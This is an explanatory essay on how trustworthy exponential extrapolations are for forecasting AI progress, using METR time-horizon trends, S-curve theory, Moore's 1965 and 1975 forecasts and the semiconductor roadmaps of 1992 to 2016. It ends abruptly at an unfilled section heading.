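# How trustworthy are exponential trend extrapolations for forecasting AI progress

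## What an exponential extrapolation assumes

A quantity grows exponentially when it is multiplied by the same factor in each equal period of time, such as doubling every year or rising tenfold every decade. On a logarithmic scale, where each equal step up the axis multiplies the quantity by the same amount, this growth makes a straight line. An exponential extrapolation extends that line past the last data point to get a forecast.

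The best-known example comes from computer chips, which are pieces of silicon carrying many tiny electrical switches, called transistors, and the wiring between them. In 1965 the engineer Gordon Moore drew a nearly straight line through five data points and predicted steady doubling of the components on a chip, as the lithography specialist Chris Mack recounts in IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law*. Chipmakers advance by manufacturing generations, or nodes. Each new node traditionally shrinks a chip's features to about 0.7 of their former size, which roughly halves the area of each transistor (0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.5) and fits about twice as many into the same space.

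AI forecasters extrapolate several quantities. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to score models. METR, a research nonprofit, tracks the time horizon, which is the time a human professional needs for the tasks that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%.

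### Fitting the line

Suppose a quantity y starts at a level a and doubles every d months. After t months it stands at

y = a · 2^(t/d)

and taking logarithms to base 2 gives

log₂ y = log₂ a + t/d

which is a straight line with slope 1/d. The doubling time d is all that a forecaster needs from the slope. Ordinary least squares regression finds the line by minimising the squared vertical distances between the line and the data points. Because those distances are logarithmic, a miss by a factor of two counts the same at two seconds as at two hours.

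Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, applied this method to METR's data. They timed skilled people on software and research tasks, ran AI models on the same tasks, estimated each model's 50% time horizon and regressed its logarithm on the model's release date. The horizons ranged from 2 seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) to 110 minutes for its o3 (2025). The slope gave a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240. The fitted line reaches 167 hours, a working month for a person, in mid-2029. Starting instead from o3's own 110 minutes, the six and a half doublings needed would be complete around the end of 2028. This date is earlier because o3 was above the fitted line, a gap that the regression treats as scatter.

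Small changes in the doubling time produce large changes in the forecast. Over three years, a quantity that doubles every 7 months grows about 35-fold, while one that doubles every 3.6 months grows 1,024-fold. Even the interval around the single METR estimate, 166 to 240 days, gives 97-fold growth over three years at the short end and 24-fold at the long end.

In an exponential extrapolation, measurement errors affect forecast dates less than forecast levels. If every horizon in the METR data were wrong by a factor of ten, the forecast date would move by 3.3 doublings, or a little under two years. This robustness is a large part of the method's appeal. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) supports it with a reanalysis that carried the uncertainty in the human completion times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every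 variation, while a systematic error as large as the spread between people shifted the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

These intervals measure how precisely the data determine a trend line, assuming there is one, and don't cover the possibility that the trend changes. Kwa and colleagues attribute most of their uncertainty to future changes in the trend and to doubts about whether the tasks resemble real work, but their sensitivity analysis leaves both out. The forecast also depends on the starting date. Fitting only their models from 2024 and 2025 would bring the one-month horizon forward to 2027 or even late 2026, though only seven models support that steeper line. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of coding agents, handles this by fitting one line from 2019 and another from 2023 and extending both to a working year of 2,000 hours. Its dates, like those of every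 forecast of this kind, hold only "if the fitted trend continues".

### Why an S-curve looks exponential at first

Growth in the real world usually meets a limit sooner or later. An S-curve looks exponential at first, then slows and levels off at a ceiling, and *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of extrapolation methods, found it the most widely used growth curve in the articles it covered. The usual formula is the logistic:

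y = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here L is the ceiling, k is the initial growth rate and t₀ is the time when the curve reaches half its ceiling. The curve's relative growth rate is k(1 − y/L). When y is much smaller than L, the term in brackets is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential, with a doubling time of about ln 2 / k.

The matching exponential is L · e^(k(t − t₀)). Dividing the logistic by it gives 1 − y/L, so the percentage by which the logistic falls below the exponential equals the percentage of its ceiling it has reached. At 10% of its ceiling, it is only 10% below the exponential. The table shows one such curve with an initial doubling time of 7 months.

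| Share of ceiling reached | Exponential overshoots by a factor of | Time relative to the 10% mark |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | 24 months before |
| 10% | 1.11 | – |
| 25% | 1.33 | 11 months after |
| 50% | 2 | 22 months after |
| 90% | 10 | 44 months after |

A 10% shortfall below an exponential trend is very hard to detect in AI data. METR (2026) reported that the upper confidence bound for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the estimated time horizon, even after METR added longer tasks, which lowered it from 4.4 times. A trend could therefore be less than two years from the midpoint of its S-curve and still look exponential.

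*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong et al., 2021) shows that better data would not always help predict where growth will level off. It constructs S-curves that are exactly exponential until they reach half their ceiling. Two such curves with very different ceilings can be identical while both are below that point, so even infinitely many noise-free measurements from that stage could not distinguish them. A known ceiling makes the problem easier. Benchmark scores cannot exceed 100%, but time horizons have no obvious ceiling.

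Fitting an S-curve instead of an exponential introduces its own bias. Sandberg and colleagues found that S-curves fitted to early data tend to place the slowdown close to the present and the ceiling at about twice the current level, whatever the truth. Their main example is oil. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that global production would peak between 1985 and 2000, and others have announced imminent peaks ever since while production kept rising. The survey *Forecasting* (2020) describes the same bias, in which fitting programs flatten the curve as early and as low as their constraints allow, and noisier data make this worse. A good fit to early data, whether of an S-curve or a straight line, is therefore weak evidence about whether growth will soon slow or continue.

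### How S-curves add up to a line

A trend can continue after one of the technologies behind it reaches its ceiling. If a new technology takes off as the old one levels off, and each ceiling is higher than the last by a similar factor, the sum of their curves rises in steps around a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

*Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density* (Burg and Ausubel, 2021) found this pattern in the number of transistors per unit area on Fairchild and Intel chips from 1959 to 2013. In each of six waves, density rose at least tenfold within about six years and then barely grew for at least three. Tenfold growth every nine years means a doubling time of 2.7 years, close to the 33 months the paper gets by fitting a plain exponential to the data from 1973 onwards. *The real cost of sequencing* (Muir, Li and colleagues, 2016) similarly describes the near-yearly doubling of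 hard-drive storage density over two and a half decades as the sum of S-curves for five storage technologies.

On this account, a long extrapolation assumes that successors will keep arriving roughly on time, though the forecaster usually can't name them. The fit doesn't help much with this, because six logistic curves have eighteen adjustable parameters, enough to describe the past, but none of them gives the date of a seventh wave. A successor can also be much better than the trend requires. The cost of sequencing DNA fell at roughly the pace of Moore's law in the decade before 2008. Then new machines took over, and Muir and colleagues put the cost of a personal genome at $340,000 in 2008 and $4,200 in 2015.

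### Inputs, efficiency and results

What the vertical axis measures matters a lot. Some trends track inputs, such as money or training compute. Others track efficiency, which is output per unit of input, such as operations per dollar or the loss a developer can reach with a given amount of compute. Still others track results, meaning what a machine can do, such as how fast a processor runs or the length of task an AI model can finish.

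Inputs and efficiency multiply, so on a logarithmic scale their growth rates add. Suppose spending on training doubles every year and operations per dollar double every two years. Training compute then doubles one and a half times a year, or once every eight months. If spending levels off, compute doubles only every two years. Someone who had plotted only compute would see its growth slow suddenly without seeing why.

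A trend in results can also fail while the underlying trends continue. Transistors kept shrinking after the early 2000s, but Dennard scaling, the rule that a smaller transistor at a lower voltage runs faster for the same power per unit of area, no longer held. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) rate AI compute trends as a highly robust signal, the continuation of scaling laws (fitted formulas that relate a model's loss to its size, data and compute) as a medium one, and specific predicted dates as a weak one. They note that the dates have no track record and shift a lot with the assumptions used. They add that even the compute signal is limited, because compute is necessary for capability but does not guarantee it.

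Benchmark results also differ from performance on the work people care about. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons inferred from benchmark scores with figures from OpenAI and Google on real work inside the two companies. At an 80% success rate, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Both sets of numbers could be accurate, since they describe different tasks, but a forecast about research work needs figures from real work.

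### Four ways to fail

Forecasters can get the growth rate wrong and later revise it. In 1975, Moore changed his forecast from a doubling every year to a doubling every two years, which cut the predicted growth over a decade from 1,024-fold to 32-fold.

Sometimes an expected step comes late. Chipmakers had planned to print finer features with extreme ultraviolet light as early as 2004, but IEEE Spectrum was still describing repeated delays in 2015. A delay does limited damage to an extrapolation if growth then resumes at the old rate, because the whole trend line only shifts to later dates.

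People may also replace the measure. The chip industry named its generations after memory capacity in the 1980s and after the size of transistor features from the early 1990s. METR's chart has reached a similar point. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that the last model on the chart dates from May 2026. By November, METR's own *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warned that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Once a measure is replaced, nobody can score the original forecast. The change can also hide a slowdown, since an industry whose old measure has stopped rising has reason to quote one that is still rising.

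Finally, growth can stop. Dennard scaling relied on steep cuts in transistor voltage, which ended because ever-smaller transistors leaked current even when switched off.

### Forecasts that people act on

A self-fulfilling forecast comes true partly because people act on it. Sarma and colleagues quote Moore as saying that his own law had become "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every chipmaker knew that a company that failed to keep up with the curve would fall behind. Acting on a forecast can also make it wrong, as when people stay at home because of a grim epidemic forecast and the epidemic shrinks.

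If companies spend whatever it takes to stay on a trend line, a good fit reflects their effort as well as the technology. The trend is then safe to extrapolate only while the next step remains physically possible and worth its price.

### Why chips, and whether the comparison holds

Chips are the usual comparison for AI partly because their record covers half a century, includes forecasts written down in advance, and contains all four kinds of failure. The two are also directly linked, since AI models run on chips. Discover reports an analysis by Jaime Sevilla and colleagues in which training compute doubled every 17 to 29 months between 1959 and 2010, roughly the pace of Moore's law, before growth sped up.

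An essay in Fortune (2025) argued that AI scaling laws, like Moore's law, are only observations and might not hold forever, and that better word prediction is not the same as comprehension. The first point seems right, but it does little to settle whether the laws are useful for forecasting, since Moore's law was useful for decades.

The objection about measurement is more fundamental. A transistor count is a physical quantity, and a doubling in 1975 meant the same as a doubling in 1995. Nguyen and Fithian point out that a time horizon is a statistical estimate, and they tested whether multiplying the human time for a task by a given factor always makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Across METR's 228 tasks, it did not. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although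 both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth in the chart, but their result means that equal steps up its axis do not represent equal gains in ability.

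## Moore's forecasts of 1965 and 1975

In 1965 Moore directed research at Fairchild Semiconductor, a Californian chipmaker. Integrated circuits, or chips, cost more than the same circuits built from separate parts, so the military bought most of them. Laws recounts in *Moore's Law@50* (2015) that Moore's forecast began as an internal Fairchild document meant to win over customers. The forecast's main claim was that complex chips would become the cheapest way to buy electronics.

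### The cheapest chip

In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) described how the cost per component depends on the number of components on a chip. Putting more components in the same package spreads the cost of the silicon and packaging, so each component gets cheaper. But adding components also lowers the yield, the share of chips that work, and beyond some point the cost of the failed chips exceeds the savings. Cost per component therefore follows a U-shaped curve as the number of components increases, with a minimum that depends on that year's technology.

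A simplified model, which is not Moore's own, shows what moves the minimum. If a chip costs C to make and each of its n components works with probability p, independently of the others, the cost per component on a working chip is

C / (n · pⁿ)

The cost per component is lowest when the number of components on a chip, n, is about 1/(1 − p), where p is the probability that each one works. If one component in 50 fails, the lowest-cost design has about 50 components, and halving the failure rate doubles that number. Moore (2006) recalled in *Moore's Law at 40* that sceptics at the time used similar reasoning with much worse numbers. They raised a transistor yield of 20% to the eighth power for a circuit with eight transistors, which gives about one working circuit in 400,000. Their estimate was far too pessimistic because chipmakers were already getting yields on ordinary integrated circuits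 comparable to those on single transistors.

In 1965, Moore estimated that the cost per component was lowest in circuits with 50 components. He expected that number to reach about 1,000 by 1970, at a tenth of the cost per component. The number had roughly doubled each year, and he saw no reason for the rate to change much for at least ten years, so he forecast 65,000 components per circuit by 1975.

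Moore also checked that a chip with 65,000 components was physically possible. It would fit into about a quarter of a square inch at the manufacturing tolerances of 1965. Heat could escape through the flat surface, and he thought that better yields needed engineering effort but no new science.

### Five data points

Moore did not name the chips in his chart. In *Madeleine Moment Connects Moore’s Law Artifacts*, Laws (2019) worked out what they probably were from a handwritten note by Moore and a photograph that a colleague prepared for a 1967 talk. The table combines his identifications with the component counts in EEJournal's *Moore’s Law and the Seven Devices*. The 1965 chart used only the first five devices.

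| Year | Chip | Components | Yearly doubling from 1959 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | Single transistor | 1 | 1 |
| 1962 | Logic gate | 7 | 8 |
| 1963 | Half-shift register | 18 | 16 |
| 1964 | Flip-flop | 34 | 32 |
| 1965 | Decade counter | 58 | 64 |
| 1966 | Shift register | 125 | 128 |
| 1967 | Gate array | 264 (estimate) | 256 |

Moore based the 1965 point on a device with about sixty components that he said was still in Fairchild's laboratory and due for release soon. Including it made little difference to the result. A least-squares line through all five points reaches about 64,000 components in 1975, compared with about 83,000 without the 1965 point and 68,000 without the 1959 transistor.

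In 1975 the most complex chip on Moore's updated chart was a 16-kilobit memory. Moore (1995), in *Lithography and the Future of Moore’s Law*, counted it as 32,000 components, half the number he had forecast in 1965. The forecast was off by one doubling, or one year, which is a small error after growth of more than 500-fold. Moore had not expected even that much accuracy, and told Scientific American in a 1997 interview, *Gordon E. Moore*, that he "didn't really have any feeling for the precision of it".

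### Splitting the line into its parts

Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, returned to the chart and identified two measurable causes of the growth. Chips had become larger because manufacturers had reduced the density of defects in the silicon, and the lines and spaces on them had become finer, with line widths falling from about 25 micrometres in 1961 to 5 in 1975. Together these explained 640-fold growth since 1959, far short of the roughly 65,000-fold that yearly doubling implied. He credited the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", mostly better use of the area that earlier designs had devoted to isolating and connecting components.

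| Source of growth | Increase, 1959–1975 | Doublings | Moore's expectation in 1975 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger chips | 20-fold | 4.3 | Same rate for several years |
| Finer lines | 32-fold | 5.0 | Same rate in the near future |
| Cleverness | About 100-fold | 6.7 | At most another fourfold |
| Total | About 65,000-fold | 16 | Doubling every two years by about 1980 |

Moore expected the gains from clever design to run out because the last chip on his chart, a charge-coupled device (CCD), left designers almost no wasted space to remove. A CCD stores data as packets of electric charge and passes them along a row of electrodes. The electrodes sit as close together as the manufacturing process allows, and the components inside the array need no contacts. Moore expected growth to continue at the rate that larger chips and finer lines could sustain, since both were still far from any basic limit.

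Cleverness had supplied about 40% of the doublings. Moore rounded this up to half because he didn't trust the data enough to be more exact. Losing half the doublings turns a one-year doubling time into two years. The Computer History Museum's *1965* instead attributes the revision to newer data that contained more microprocessors, which were less dense than memories. Moore's own paper doesn't support this, because it bases the new slope on the packing limit and its key example is a memory chip.

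The revision was large. Starting from 32,000 components in 1975, doubling every year would give 33 million by 1985, while doubling every two years would give only 1 million.

### Right slope, wrong date

Moore allowed five years for the change to the new slope. He knew that Intel had a 64-kilobit CCD memory almost ready and a 256-kilobit one in development, and he expected these to keep the industry on the old trend for a few more years. He forecast several million components by 1985.

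The new CCD memories never went on sale. Engineers had begun to find random errors in memory chips and traced them to alpha particles, a form of radiation that the packaging gave off. A single particle could release enough charge in the silicon to wipe out stored data. Dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the standard type of computer memory, also had this problem, but CCDs were especially sensitive. Intel instead used its CCDs to study the errors and test remedies.

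Without the new CCDs, growth slowed immediately. Had yearly doubling continued until 1980, followed by doubling every two years, as Moore forecast, the 32,000 components of 1975 would have become nearly 6 million by 1985. That is almost six times as many as with a slowdown starting in 1975. Moore later blamed his error on "too much information" and redrew the forecast with the slowdown starting in 1975, as he thought he should have done originally.

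The bend probably looks sharper partly because the line starts from the 1975 CCD, an unusually advanced chip with no successor. The CCD was briefly ahead of mainstream memory chips, and the first 16-kilobit DRAMs arrived only in 1976.

### One name, several laws

Carver Mead, an engineer at the California Institute of Technology, named the forecast Moore's law. People changed what they measured under that name several times, though the name suggests a single claim that held for decades.

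In 1965 Moore's law described the number of components per chip at which each component was cheapest. By 1975 Moore was plotting the most complex chips on the market. He had reason to treat the two measures as almost the same, because the cost per component rose so steeply beyond the minimum that nobody would build a chip with many more components than the cheapest number. Still, the new measure gave him more freedom in choosing which chips to plot, and his 1975 chart has a gap between 1965 and 1968. He later explained that it was hard to find products from those years close to the limit of what factories could make.

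The gap may mean that ordinary products fell below the line and that leaving them out made growth look smoother than it was. The chips that Laws identified weaken this suspicion, because the Fairchild products for 1966 and 1967 are almost exactly on the line. They don't remove it entirely, since the colleague who chose them wanted to illustrate the trend. The chart seems to have been a fair picture of the most advanced chips but a poor one of chips in general. That distinction was lost by 1977, when Robert Noyce, Intel's other co-founder, reprinted the chart in Science with a label that no longer restricted it to "complex" circuits.

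By the early 1980s people were using the law mainly for DRAMs, which suited it well. A DRAM consists of one small cell repeated many times, so makers could fill a chip without solving a new design problem. A fit to 43 DRAMs from five generations, from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s, gives a doubling of transistors per square millimetre about every 26 months. Chips also grew in area, so the number of transistors per chip grew faster. Moore's two years was the doubling time for the number per chip, so it isn't directly comparable with the 26 months, even though people quoted both as the same law.

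Microprocessors, the chips that run programs, packed their transistors less densely and fitted this version badly. People began to measure them by speed instead, which could rise without any increase in the number of transistors, the quantity Moore had forecast. The 1989 version of Intel's 486 processor ran 20 million instructions per second, and the 1991 version ran 41 million with the same number of transistors.

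The popular figure of 18 months also refers to performance. In remarks reproduced in The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore*, Moore attributed it to Dave House of Intel, who combined a two-year doubling of components with faster transistors. The choice of version matters for a forecast because, over ten years, doubling every 18 months gives 102-fold growth, while doubling every 26 months gives 25-fold.

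Tuomi argues in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* that such interpretations often went far beyond Moore's original assumptions. Moore said in 1995 that the term "Moore's Law" had come to cover "almost anything related to the semiconductor industry" that formed a straight line when plotted on logarithmic paper.

### How much the record proves

Because people kept changing the measure, the long success of "Moore's law" as a phrase is weak evidence for extrapolation.

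People also remember successful forecasts better than failed ones. At a conference in 1964, Harry Knowles of Westinghouse predicted 250,000 logic gates on a single wafer, the silicon disc from which chips are cut, and Moore thought this ridiculous. Patrick Haggerty of Texas Instruments predicted that the industry would produce 750 million gates a year, which Moore found perceptive. The industry reached Knowles's figure, while Haggerty's was far too low. In his 1975 paper, Moore also noted that wafers had grown about as fast as chips and could be expected to keep growing. An Intel colleague later calculated that this trend implied a 57-inch wafer by 2000. When Moore told the story, manufacturers were using 300-millimetre (about 12-inch) wafers.

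The two dated forecasts do much better when scored separately. The 1965 forecast was within a factor of two after ten years. The 1975 forecast is more impressive, because Moore predicted that the slope would change, said which source of growth would stop contributing, and gave a number for the new rate. The total had followed a straight line well for sixteen years, so someone who extended only the total would have had no reason to expect a change.

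The later data fit Moore's reasoning even better than they fit his stated number. By 1975, larger chips and finer lines had multiplied components 640-fold in sixteen years, a doubling every 21 months. In 1995 Moore expected the 64-megabit DRAM, with about 67 million transistors, to reach the market that year. Growth from 32,000 components in 1975 to 67 million in 1995 is eleven doublings of about 22 months each. Over those twenty years, line widths stayed almost exactly on their old trend, and chip area grew only slightly more slowly than before.

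Inside knowledge explains some of Moore's success. He saw products a year or two before outsiders did, and he was well placed to know that Intel's engineers were running out of ways to save space. An outsider might not have spotted that limit. But knowing what would be on sale in 1977 can't explain why the other two trends lasted until 1995, and his knowledge of unreleased products caused his error about the date. He succeeded because he analysed the causes of growth separately. However, this is a single case, and Moore gave no physical reason why chip area should grow at a constant rate.

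The later part of the record is also a weaker test because Moore's forecast became partly self-fulfilling. Moore doubted that anyone planned a business around it in 1975. But he told Scientific American that the pattern later helped Japanese memory makers in particular, because each DRAM generation held four times as much as the last, so they could see what to build next. *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020) goes further, describing the law as a tool Moore designed to drive innovation, sell chips and beat competitors. Even if he meant it that way from the start, a magazine article could hardly have coordinated a whole industry in 1965. The forecasts for 1975 and the years just after it are therefore the cleanest evidence that the extrapolation itself worked, because industry roadmaps had not yet turned the expected rate into a shared plan.

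## The semiconductor roadmaps, 1992 to 2016

For more than 25 years, Moore's law held without any formal agreement among chipmakers about what to build next. In 1992 the American industry began meeting to write down what each coming process generation would need and in which year, and in 1998 the meetings expanded to the world industry. The premise of these roadmaps was that growth would continue at the pace of Moore's law. *Introduction to Technology Roadmapping* (Garcia, 1997) describes the general method, in which companies in an industry agree on performance targets, list the technologies and milestones that could meet them, and choose a common path for research.

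### From a forecast to a shared plan

American chipmakers began planning together because they were losing ground to Japan, whose government and companies had run joint research projects since the 1970s. In 1987 the US government agreed to pay half the cost of SEMATECH, a research consortium of American chipmakers with a budget of $200 million a year. *International Technology Roadmaps* (Spencer and Seidel, 2004) gives an insider's account of the next steps, since Spencer later ran the consortium.

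In April 1991 a federal advisory committee brought nearly 100 people to a workshop called MicroTech 2000 to consider whether the industry could develop a process with 0.12-micrometre features by 2000. That would be about one generation ahead of forecasts at the time. The participants thought it could be done, though others in the industry questioned whether the faster pace would be profitable. The committee was about to disband, so it asked the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American trade body, to take over the work. Gordon Moore, then Intel's chairman, led the association's technology committee.

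In November 1992 about 200 people from companies, universities and government met for three days in Irving, Texas, with Moore as general chair. The workshop started from the technology of 1992 and set targets for the next five generations, three years apart, whereas MicroTech 2000 had aimed at a single generation.

| | 1992 | 1995 | 1998 | 2001 | 2004 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature size (micrometres) | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
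| Bits per DRAM chip | 16 Mb | 64 Mb | 256 Mb | 1 Gb | 4 Gb | 16 Gb |
| DRAM chip area (mm²) | 132 | 200 | 320 | 500 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Processing cost per cm² of wafer | $4.00 | $3.90 | $3.80 | $3.70 | $3.60 | $3.50 |

The organisers extended historical trends to get these figures. Memory capacity quadruples every three years, or doubles every 18 months. The last row was new, because no earlier roadmap had treated production cost as a main target. The processing cost per bit falls about 150-fold over the fifteen years. Cheaper processing of each square centimetre contributes a factor of only 1.14, and almost all the rest had to come from fitting more bits into the same area.

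### From the table to the laboratories

Eleven working groups took the table as their starting point. Each covered one area, such as lithography (printing the circuit pattern on the wafer) or interconnect (the wiring between transistors), and worked out what its technology would have to achieve in each generation. The groups also divided up the cost target, allotting 35% of the processing cost to lithography, 25% to metal layers and etching, 20% to cleaning, 15% to furnaces and implants, and 5% to measurement. Because a change in one area affected the others, the groups alternated between separate and joint sessions until they agreed.

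A new generation of chips needs all its tools and materials at about the same time. A company that finishes a new exposure machine on schedule can't sell many of them if the light-sensitive coatings or the masks are late. It also has to start development years before any chipmaker places an order. A date published in the roadmap gave suppliers some assurance that the other tools and materials, and the customers, would be ready.

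The plan also affected who paid for research. Kyu, in *Semiconductor Technology Roadmaps*, describes how it divided responsibility across its fifteen years. Companies were expected to fund their own work on the nearest two generations, where engineers mostly understood what they needed. The whole industry would support feasibility studies of competing technologies for the third and fourth generations. Universities, government laboratories and consortia would lead the search for ideas for the fifth generation and beyond. The roadmap contained no budgets and assigned no projects, so its effect depended on organisations choosing to plan by it. Spencer and Seidel report that many did. In 1993 SEMATECH's board started new programmes in design, testing and packaging after the workshop found that investment was unbalanced.

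In 1994, about 300 people revised the plan, which was the most detailed technology forecast of its time. Many experts doubted that the industry could keep quadrupling the complexity of chips every three years until 2010. But Spencer and Seidel recall that the participants could not agree on how to forecast a slowdown, so the coordinating committee extrapolated Moore's law for another fifteen years.

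### Beating the published dates

The 1994 edition kept the generations three years apart. Each chipmaker could see from its dates when competitors expected to have the next process. Keeping to the schedule would give a company no advantage, but one that had the process a year early could sell faster or cheaper chips than its rivals. Suppliers that wanted orders from their earliest customers had to be ready by then too.

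The roadmap committee dated each generation of chip technology from the month when a factory first shipped 10,000 chips made with it. From 2000, it also required a second company to follow within three months. The dates therefore tracked the few leading companies, and each new edition used their progress as the starting point for the whole industry's schedule.

SEMATECH deliberately added to the pressure. Flamm (2009), in *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination*, reports that under Spencer, who took over in 1992, the consortium explicitly aimed to cut the interval between generations from three years to two. Flamm, an economist, is not a detached observer, because as a Defense Department official he had helped devise the policy of opening SEMATECH to foreign companies.

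The 250-nanometre (0.25-micrometre) generation arrived in 1997, a year before the date given in the 1994 edition. The 1997 edition then allowed only two years for the step to 180 nanometres and, according to Flamm, for later steps too. According to the committee's history in *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics*, the tables for the 2000 update, its members first identified the faster trend in 1998 and 1999.

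The committee did not expect the faster pace to last. While preparing the 1999 edition, its members discussed moving 130 nanometres up from 2002 to 2001, but they returned to three-year steps and kept the 2002 date. Chipmakers reached 130 nanometres in 2001, a year earlier than the roadmap forecast.

| Generation | 1994 edition | 1999 edition | 2001 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 nm | 1998 | – | 1997 (reached) |
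| 180 nm | 2001 | 1999 | 1999 (reached) |
| 130 nm | 2004 | 2002 | 2001 (reached) |
| 100 nm | 2007 | 2005 | 2003 |

The 2001 edition brought 100 nanometres forward by two years and again forecast three-year steps for the later generations. Kahng (2002), who chaired the roadmap's working group on chip design, presented these steps as the expected outcome in *ITRS-2001 Overview* but added "so we have said before". His scepticism was justified, since by Kyu's dates Intel's processors reached 65 nanometres in 2006, 32 in 2010 and 22 in 2012, while the 2001 edition had forecast them for 2007, 2013 and 2016. The comparison is loose because the roadmap defined a generation by the spacing of lines on memory chips, while Intel was naming processes for logic chips.

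MicroTech 2000 came closest of the schedules from the early 1990s, although the industry had questioned its economics. It called for engineering samples at 0.12 micrometres by 2000, and volume production at 0.13 micrometres began in 2001. The dates in the 1992 and 1994 roadmaps were about three years too late.

These misses are hard to score as forecasting errors because the figures were also targets. Kahng listed "Requirement" versus "Prediction" as one of the roadmap's unresolved tensions. The committee described its dates as best current estimates, but in the *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2001), or ITRS, it also called the overall table a "top-down business incentive", meant to offset the working groups' caution. Even with this deliberate push, the forecasts of the late 1990s underestimated the pace of progress.

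### The red brick wall

Each working group coloured the cells of its tables. White meant that manufacturers had a solution and were optimising it, yellow meant that they knew of one, and red meant that nobody knew of a solution they could manufacture with reasonable confidence. Engineers called a column of red cells the "red brick wall" because it looked like a barrier. Kahng also defined a red brick as something that requires billions of dollars of research.

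Red cells covered two situations. In some, the experts expected the industry to reach the number eventually, perhaps late, by a method not yet found. In others, they thought it never would, either because a different approach would make the number irrelevant or because progress would stop. Readers could not tell from the colour which situation applied. The committee also complained in the 2001 ITRS that some readers ignored the colours and treated every number as certain to be reached.

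The 1999 edition put a possible wall at 100 nanometres, in 2005. Two years later the committee changed the date to 2003. The missing solutions were for a particular feature size, so the wall came closer each time the schedule was accelerated. The industry got past it, so anyone who had taken it as the end date for Moore's law was wrong. The red cells were more useful as a list of what engineers still had to invent.

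The revisions to one row show how hard it was to predict when progress would hit a wall. Kyu collected the targets that successive editions set for the area of a DRAM cell, the circuit that stores one bit. The 2001 edition marked the targets from 2013 onward in red, meaning that the industry knew of no way to meet them. The industry knew of a solution by 2007, and none of the row's targets were red by 2013.

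| Edition | Cell area forecast for 2013 | Cell area forecast for 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 4.1 | – |
| 2003 | 6.1 | 2.5 |
| 2005 | 6.1 | 2.4 |
| 2007 | 6.1 | 2.4 |
| 2009 | 3.8 | 1.3 |
| 2011 | 3.1 | 1.3 |
| 2013 | 4.7 | 1.6 |
| 2017 | – | 2.7 |

The areas are in thousandths of a square micrometre. If we treat the figure an edition gives for its own year as the outcome, the 2001 forecast for 2013 was 13% too small, while the 2011 forecast, made only two years ahead, was 33% too small. For 2017, the 2003 forecast, made fourteen years ahead, was within 10% of the outcome, while the 2009 and 2011 forecasts were off by a factor of two. The working group had sped up its targets after a breakthrough in transistor structure around 2007 and then had to slow them again. Moore had made a similar mistake in 1975, when his knowledge of unreleased memory chips led him to expect the slowdown later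 than it came. These comparisons cover only one row and two target years, but in both years the older forecasts were more accurate than most of the better-informed revisions.

### A red item that was solved

The insulator inside the transistor was among the most serious red items in 2001. A transistor's gate is an electrode that switches a current in the silicon beneath it, and a thin insulating layer separates the two. The gate's control over the current depends on the capacitance per unit of area,

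C = κε₀ / t

where t is the thickness of the insulator, κ is the dielectric constant of its material and ε₀ is a physical constant. Smaller transistors need a higher C. For decades engineers had raised it by making the layer of silicon dioxide thinner. By 2001 the layer was less than 2 nanometres thick, and so much current leaked through it that thinner layers were impractical for many battery-powered devices.

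The alternative was to raise κ, the dielectric constant, which is about 3.9 for silicon dioxide. A 5-nanometre layer of a "high-k" material with a constant of 20 has about the same capacitance as 1 nanometre of silicon dioxide but leaks far less. Engineers state their targets as the equivalent thickness of silicon dioxide. *A high-level view* (Gargini and Doering, 2002) gives the 2001 edition's target for 2005 as 0.8 to 1.3 nanometres. The row also turned red in 2005, "pending the development of a satisfactory high-k dielectric or other solution". Gargini, of Intel, chaired the international roadmap, and Doering, of Texas Instruments, was its vice chairman for the US.

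Chipmakers had to replace the gate electrode as well as the insulator. They made the electrode from polysilicon, a form of silicon, with impurities added to make it conduct. A thin layer of the electrode, next to the insulator, runs short of charge carriers and behaves like extra insulator. Boron atoms also diffuse out of the electrode. The 2001 edition warned that these effects would cancel the benefit of a high-k layer. Metal was the leading candidate to replace polysilicon.

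The working groups expected chips to need high-k insulators by about 2005, starting with low-power chips for portable devices, where leakage drains the battery. Kahng put their use in fast processors at 2007 or later. Intel introduced high-k insulators together with metal gates in its 45-nanometre processors in 2007. The roadmap had therefore identified the right problem and type of solution, and its date for fast chips was about right, but it wrongly predicted that low-power chips would adopt the insulators first.

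Despite this red cell, engineers were already studying several candidate materials in 2001, and Kyu gives 12 to 15 years as the typical time from early research to mass production for such breakthroughs. The roadmap added a shared estimate of when the old material would fail, which gave laboratories and suppliers a reason to finish the work by a particular date.

### Intel's influence and the opening to other countries

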